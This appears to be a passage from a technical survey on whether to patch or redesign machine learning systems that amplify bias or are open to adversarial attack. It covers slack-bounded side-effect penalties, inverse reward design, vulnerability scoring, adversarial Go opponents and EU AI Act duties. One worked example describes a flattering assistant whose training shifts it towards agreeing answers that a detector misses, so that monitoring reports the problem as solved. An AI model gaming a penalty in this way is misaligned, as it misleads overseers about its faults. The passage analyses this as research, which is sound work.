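A better measurement helps much more than a better threshold. If the averages were −3 and 3 instead of −2 and 2, a threshold of −1 would give both classes an ordinary error rate of 2.3%, and the average error under attack would be 11.3%. Each class's error rates would be lower than under any of the three thresholds, except that the second row has lower rates for cars, at 1.3% ordinarily and 10.8% under attack. The trade-off between fairness and robustness comes from moving a boundary through the same overlapping data. Collecting more informative inputs can reduce both faults, which no choice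 of threshold or penalty could do here.

Adversarial training also changes which features a network uses, which could increase or reduce bias. In Elimadi's small networks, it removed the weak features. Leino and colleagues had found that classifiers can amplify bias by giving many weak features too much weight, so removing them might reduce that kind of amplification. But if a network can recognise a minority's cases only by weak features, removing them would lower its accuracy for that minority. Neither study measured how adversarial training affects the treatment of social groups.

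## Choosing between a patch and a redesign

Neither small patches nor a completely new network made the Go programs secure, so a developer who finds amplified bias or a vulnerability can't assume that a bigger repair will work better.

### What severity can decide

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, bases the choice on the severity of the side effect. It recommends significant changes to the agent's model, such as a redesigned reward function, if the side effect is safety-critical. If the side effect is undesirable but less serious, designers can keep the model and add a penalty for it.

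The three researchers prefer the penalty where it is enough, because the existing model already does the assigned task reliably. A redesigned reward may make the agent worse at that task or introduce new risks. The developers would have to evaluate the agent exhaustively before redeploying it, which is expensive and would probably mean suspending the system in the meantime. The researchers suspect that many side effects are significant but not bad enough to justify a suspension.

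This advice is the survey's only argument for the last part of the remark about bias and attacks. The researchers call both outcomes serious and think serious side effects warrant a redesign. If severity is a poor guide to the right repair, that part of the remark has little support.

Severity is hard to use as a criterion for adversarial weaknesses, because almost all of them can look severe. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) tried scoring one such weakness, the tendency of classifiers trained by gradient descent to misclassify inputs that an attacker has chosen. They used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software from 0 to 10.

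The score reflects the reasonable worst case. An attacker might reach the classifier over a network and automate the attack, without needing a password or any action by a user. The classifier might steer a car, so the damage could spread beyond the software, and a crash would put the car out of service. The score was 10.0, the maximum, even assuming that no confidential information leaked. Spring and colleagues expected most flaws in trained models to score above 9.0, which counts as critical.

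If a team redesigned every system with a critical flaw, it would have to redesign nearly every classifier, including one that sorts holiday photographs. In 2020 it would also have had no safer alternative, since Spring and colleagues knew of no secure way to train a model by gradient descent. They suspect that the system for scoring flaws is at fault, because an algorithm has so many possible uses that its worst case has no clear limit.

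A team can avoid this problem by rating the harm where people use the system, but the rating still won't show what kind of repair would work. A classifier that predicts the majority class too often might do serious harm in a hospital and yet be fixed by changing one threshold, whereas a Go program that loses to a strange opponent harms nobody, but more than a year of extra training didn't fix the weakness. Severity is more useful for deciding whether a system should stay in use while its developers repair it.

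### A penalty with a limit on its cost

For side effects that don't justify a redesign, Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2020), in *A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects*, proposed a penalty that can't take over the agent's task. The assigned task comes first. The designers set a *slack*, δ, which is the most task value they are willing to give up, and the agent then reduces the side effect as far as it can within that limit. If V(π) is the expected task value of a policy π and V* is the best possible value, the agent picks the policy with the smallest side-effect penalty among those with

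V(π) ≥ V* − δ

Suppose the box-pushing robot can get a task value of 100 at best, and its designers allow a slack of 5. It has four candidate policies:

| Policy | Task value | Side-effect penalty | Within the slack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across the rug | 100 | 40 | Yes |
| Across one corner | 97 | 12 | Yes |
| Along the edge | 95 | 3 | Yes |
| Around the rug | 90 | 0 | No |

The robot pushes the box along the edge because that policy has the lowest penalty of the three policies with a task value of at least 95.

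An ordinary penalty would instead subtract w × penalty from the task value. With w = 0.1 the robot would go straight across the rug, with w = 0.5 along the edge, and with w = 2 around it. To choose w, the designers would need to know how much dirt is worth a second of delay, and they might discover a bad choice only by trial. With a slack, they set the most delay they can accept and know in advance that the robot won't exceed it.

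When a task takes many steps, the algorithm applies the limit at each one. It allows only actions whose value is within (1 − γ)δ of the best available, where γ is the weight the agent gives to a reward one step later. If γ is 0.95, a slack δ of 5 allows a loss of 0.25 per step. These losses total at most 5, but the rule excludes some policies that lose more in a single step and would still meet the overall limit.

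The limit restricts how much task value can be lost, but not how much the rug can be damaged. If the owner refuses to accept any penalty above 2, none of the three policies within the slack is acceptable. The algorithm will still return the edge route. It always has a policy to return because the one with the best task value always satisfies the limit. For this reason, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar consider the method unsuitable for safety-critical effects. A developer who wants to rule out policies above a certain penalty has to add that constraint separately.

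The owner could also allow more slack. In a longer paper from 2022, Saisubramanian and colleagues calculate the smallest slack that avoids a side effect altogether. They solve the task once as usual and once with every harmful action removed, and take the difference in value. Here the difference is 100 − 90 = 10. If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't finish without touching it, so the calculation returns infinity and no slack is large enough.

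In that case, a person can change the room. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this *environment shaping*, and choose the change that maximises

reduction in the side-effect penalty − cost of the change

Removing the rug would cost 5 and avoid a penalty of 40, a net gain of 35. This counts as a patch here because the robot's target, data and design stay the same, but it eliminates a side effect that replanning could not.

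A slack can also lead to poor trade-offs. If the edge route had a penalty of 11.9 instead of 3, the robot would still choose it over the corner, giving up two points of task value to reduce the penalty by 0.1 points.

The agent has to learn the penalties. Saisubramanian and colleagues compared several kinds of simulated feedback in two small worlds, one with boxes and rugs and one with cars and puddles. Correcting the agent as it worked took few samples, but a person would have to watch it constantly. Strict approval or disapproval of randomly chosen actions greatly reduced side effects after 500 samples. Demonstrations were less reliable because the agent learned nothing about situations the demonstrator hadn't visited. When side effects were avoidable, the slack needed to avoid them was typically within 15% of the task's expected cost.

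All of this depended on what the agent could perceive. Once its description of the world no longer included the type of floor, the agent could not tell rug from bare floor, and it did worse at avoiding the side effect.

A developer could apply the same idea to bias by accepting a small loss in accuracy, such as half a percentage point, and choosing the classifier that amplifies bias least within that limit. One example would be choosing a stronger weight decay in the experiments by Hall and colleagues. But the developer needs data on which groups people belong to in order to measure amplification, and without that data has the same problem as the robot that can't see the rug.

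*Minimizing Negative Side Effects in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems* (Choudhury, Saisubramanian and colleagues, 2024) extended the slack method to side effects that arise from interactions between agents. In two simulated domains, agents that coordinated avoided these effects better than those that did not.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

A redesign can make use of the old reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the designer's written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, and infers the intended reward from it. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the central assumption that designers are likely to choose a reward if it leads to behaviour they truly value in the training environment. The reward may be a poor guide in other environments.

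Write r for the intended reward and r̃ for the stated one. The assumption is then

P(r̃ | r) ∝ exp(κ × value, according to r, of the behaviour that r̃ produces in training)

where κ measures how reliably designers choose good rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward:

P(r | r̃) ∝ P(r̃ | r) × P(r)

Suppose a robot can cross a rug in 10 seconds or go around it in 20. Its stated reward subtracts one point per second and ignores rugs. The robot starts by assigning equal probability to the owner losing 0, 5 or 20 points if it crosses the rug. The only other reward the designer might have written forbids crossing rugs.

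If the training room contained this rug, ignoring it would have cost the designer 10 + c points, where c is the true cost of crossing, and forbidding it would have cost 20. The chance that the designer ignored rugs is then σ(κ(10 − c)), with σ as in the Bradley–Terry model. With κ = 0.2, the robot's beliefs become:

| True cost of crossing | Chance that the designer would ignore rugs | Belief if the training room had a rug | Belief if it had none |
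|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 51% | 33% |
| 5 | 73% | 42% | 33% |
| 20 | 12% | 7% | 33% |

If a designer saw the robot cross a rug and still left rugs out of the reward, they probably didn't mind much. But if the training room had no rugs, a reward that penalised crossing them would have led to the same behaviour as one that didn't. The omission is then no evidence either way, and the robot should stay uncertain about whether the designer minds.

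The robot then has to act on this uncertainty. When it first meets a rug, it expects to lose 18.3 points on average by crossing and 20 by taking the detour, so a robot that relied on the average would cross. Inverse reward design uses *risk-averse planning* instead. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several versions, one of which maximises the worst-case reward. Under that version the robot takes the detour, because it could lose as many as 30 points by crossing.

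Hadfield-Menell and colleagues report that the approach can reduce both side effects and reward hacking, but it does not scale well. It requires computing the behaviour that would result from each reward the designer might have written, and a realistic system has too many possible rewards for that. Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar note that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

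Inverse reward design would also do little for the care-management algorithm. It relies on the designer's judgement about the training environment, and in that case the fault was already in the training data. The method would treat the choice of cost as evidence that the developers wanted something close to cost. It suits objectives that work where the designers tested them but fail in new environments.

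### Five questions for a developer

The evidence on causes and repairs suggests five questions. They are a synthesis, and nobody has tested them as a procedure on real products.

1. Does every good solution of the present objective have the fault?
2. Can developers measure the fault reliably enough to penalise it?
3. Will an opponent adapt to the repair?
4. How severe is the harm, and can anyone reverse it?
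5. What would a redesign cost or endanger?

If the system is already in use, the most urgent consideration is how severe the harm could be. If a failure could leave people without treatment or cause a crash, the operators may have to suspend the system or hand its decisions to people before understanding the cause. They can leave it running if the harm is a wrong caption that someone can edit.

The choice between a patch and a redesign depends mainly on whether a model can perform well without the fault. If trained copies of a model reach the same score and only some are biased, developers can keep a less biased copy, or add a term to the objective that favours such copies, with little loss in performance. If every good solution is biased, a penalty for bias will conflict with the objective throughout training, and the objective may need replacing. Before replacing it, developers should check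 whether the copies share the bias for another reason, such as a gap in the data.

A penalty also needs a good measure of the fault, and stronger optimisation makes errors in the measure more harmful. In the earlier example about muscle and fat, a starting model agreed with the user's false belief in 30% of its answers, each of which scored one point more than a correction. Suppose that the developers subtract a point from agreeing answers, but their detector misses a fifth of them, perhaps those that only imply agreement. The results under different levels of optimisation pressure are:

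| Optimisation pressure (β) | Agreeing answers, no penalty | Agreeing answers, with penalty | Share of agreeing answers that the detector misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 20% |
| 2 | 76% | 49% | 65% |
| 4 | 96% | 83% | 93% |

The penalty helps at every level above zero. But training shifts the model towards the answers that escape detection, so a detector that caught 80% of agreeing answers before training catches only 7% at the highest pressure. A developer who used the same detector to check the result would think the problem had almost disappeared.

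Human opponents search for gaps too. Testing a repair against the attack that prompted it reveals little about how it will handle the next one, as the Go results showed, so developers should let a new attacker study the repaired system. If no repair works, they can still make attacks harder. Spring and colleagues distinguish a *fix*, which removes a weakness or retires the system, from a *mitigation*, which reduces its impact. They discuss a printed T-shirt that hides its wearer from two systems that detect people in pictures. A building's operator could require visitors to wear a uniform, or could switch to infrared cameras, because a heat pattern is much harder to make than a printed shirt.

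The drawbacks of a redesign include the harm that continues while developers work on it. Suppose a fault does 10 units of harm a month. A patch would halve that immediately, and a redesign would remove 90% of it but take eight months.

| Choice | Harm over one year | Harm over three years |
|---|---|---|
| Patch only | 60 | 180 |
| Redesign only, with the old system in use meanwhile | 84 | 108 |
| Patch now, then redesign | 44 | 68 |

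If the team can do only one, the patch is better over one year and the redesign is better over three. Doing both is best over either period, if the team has the resources. Suspending the system would prevent the harm during the eight months, but people would lose any benefits it provides. The figures assume that the redesign works, but a redesign can fail, as the new Go network did.

The case for a redesign is strongest when every good solution has the fault and the developers know of a better target. A patch is the natural choice when some good solutions lack the fault and a reliable measure can identify them. When developers have neither a better target nor a reliable measure, they can restrict what the system decides, which also counts as a redesign.

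### The questions applied to four systems

The table applies the questions to the care-management score, a picture classifier that amplifies gender bias, an assistant trained on human preferences, and KataGo.

| | Health-cost score | Picture classifier | Preference-trained assistant | Go program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do all good solutions have the fault? | Yes, an accurate predictor of cost underrates some patients' need | No, almost equally accurate versions amplify less | On some prompts, where the reward favours agreement | Probably, if training consists of self-play |
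| Can developers measure it? | Yes, with health records and data on race | Yes, but scores for rare combinations are noisy | Only roughly in free text | Yes, for attacks they know |
| Will an opponent adapt? | Unlikely | Not for this fault | Training itself can exploit an imperfect penalty | Yes |
| How severe and reversible is it? | Missed care, sometimes irreversible | Usually a wrong label that people can correct | From mild flattery to harmful advice | A lost game |
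| What would redesign cost? | Little: a new label with the same inputs | Little to drop the gender output, more to collect new data | A lot: new comparisons and retraining | A lot for a new network, which kept the weakness |
| Suggested repair | Redesign: replace the label | Patch: move the threshold | Patch and weaker optimisation now, better comparisons later | Patch known attacks; test a redesign that changes the training opponents |

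The health-cost score is the easiest case because all the answers support using a new label. The redesign was also much smaller than the phrase "entire model redesign" suggests, since the inputs and training process stayed the same.

The questions apply to each fault separately, not to the system as a whole. The picture classifier, for example, may also be open to attack, and a different threshold won't stop an opponent who adapts. Its developers might need a new threshold for the bias and adversarial training for the attacks. They would have to measure both faults after each repair, because repairing one can worsen the other.

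For the assistant, the answers conflict. Its objective is incorrect, which favours a redesign, but nobody has a measure of good advice that could replace human approval. A penalty takes less work but relies on detectors that miss some cases. Weaker optimisation reduces the damage from both problems but also gives up some of the improvement that training was meant to bring. Returning to an earlier version of GPT-4o was a sensible first step for OpenAI because the company could do it before it knew which change had caused the flattery.

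Judged by severity alone, the Go program would need only a penalty or something equally modest, since the harm is trivial. But earlier repairs have failed, which suggests that a lasting fix needs a different training objective. Because the harm is trivial, the developers can wait until someone has shown that training against more varied opponents works.

### Why small repairs can be expensive

A patch to a machine learning system is often neither quick nor contained, which weakens the case for choosing one over a redesign. It may mean retraining the model, and Musser and colleagues add that retraining can make the model worse on ordinary inputs. A weakness in a trained model usually comes from how the data and the training algorithm interact, so there may be no particular part to replace.

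Musser and colleagues warn that a mitigation, like an attack, may not carry over from one version of a model to another. Some companies retrain their models continuously on new data, and others send out a central model that each customer adapts. The researchers expect developers to leave more systems online with known weaknesses than they would with ordinary software, and to put more effort into reducing the damage than into removing the cause.

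Even a change that takes minutes can cause trouble elsewhere. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 60 studies of *technical debt*, the problems that developers' shortcuts cause later. One of the 31 types it identifies is the *correction cascade*, in which repairing one part of a system creates a defect in another. In the paper's example, a team changes a model's threshold so that it misses fewer departing customers. The marketing department's software uses the same threshold to sort customers into groups, so it starts sending people the wrong offers.

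Trying the threshold first is still good advice because the test takes little effort, but developers need to know who uses a product's outputs before they change it. Tukur and colleagues describe *undeclared consumers*, other teams or programs that rely on a model without its developers' knowledge. A redesign is at least as likely to surprise them as a new threshold, since it may change what a score means. A health system that replaced predicted cost with predicted illness would have to warn anyone who used the old score for budgeting.

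Feedback loops also complicate redesigns. Tukur and colleagues note that once a system's outputs have influenced its later training data, developers struggle to separate what the model learned from what earlier versions caused. A new model trained on that data can inherit the old one's bias. A police department that replaced its forecasting software, for example, would also need to correct its past records for where it had sent patrols.

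The review doesn't show how common these problems are. It cites four sources for correction cascades and 27 for faulty data, and its examples are illustrations, not recorded incidents.

### What European law will require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act covers feedback loops and attacks. It requires *high-risk* systems, a legal category that includes software for selecting job applicants, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life.

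The EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and to address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. This duty doesn't cover a classifier that amplifies bias by exaggerating a majority in a single round of training, because there is no feedback loop. Other parts of the Act would have to deal with that case.

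High-risk systems must also resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, technical measures must address adversarial examples and manipulated training data. It is less clear how this applies to a job applicant who fills a résumé with phrases that raise its score, because the applicant is allowed to submit a résumé and exploits the scorer without breaking into anything.

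The article requires results and leaves the choice between a patch and a redesign to the developer. A penalty, a filter or a new target could each satisfy it if the resulting system were robust enough for its purpose.

These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own European safety rules, such as toys.
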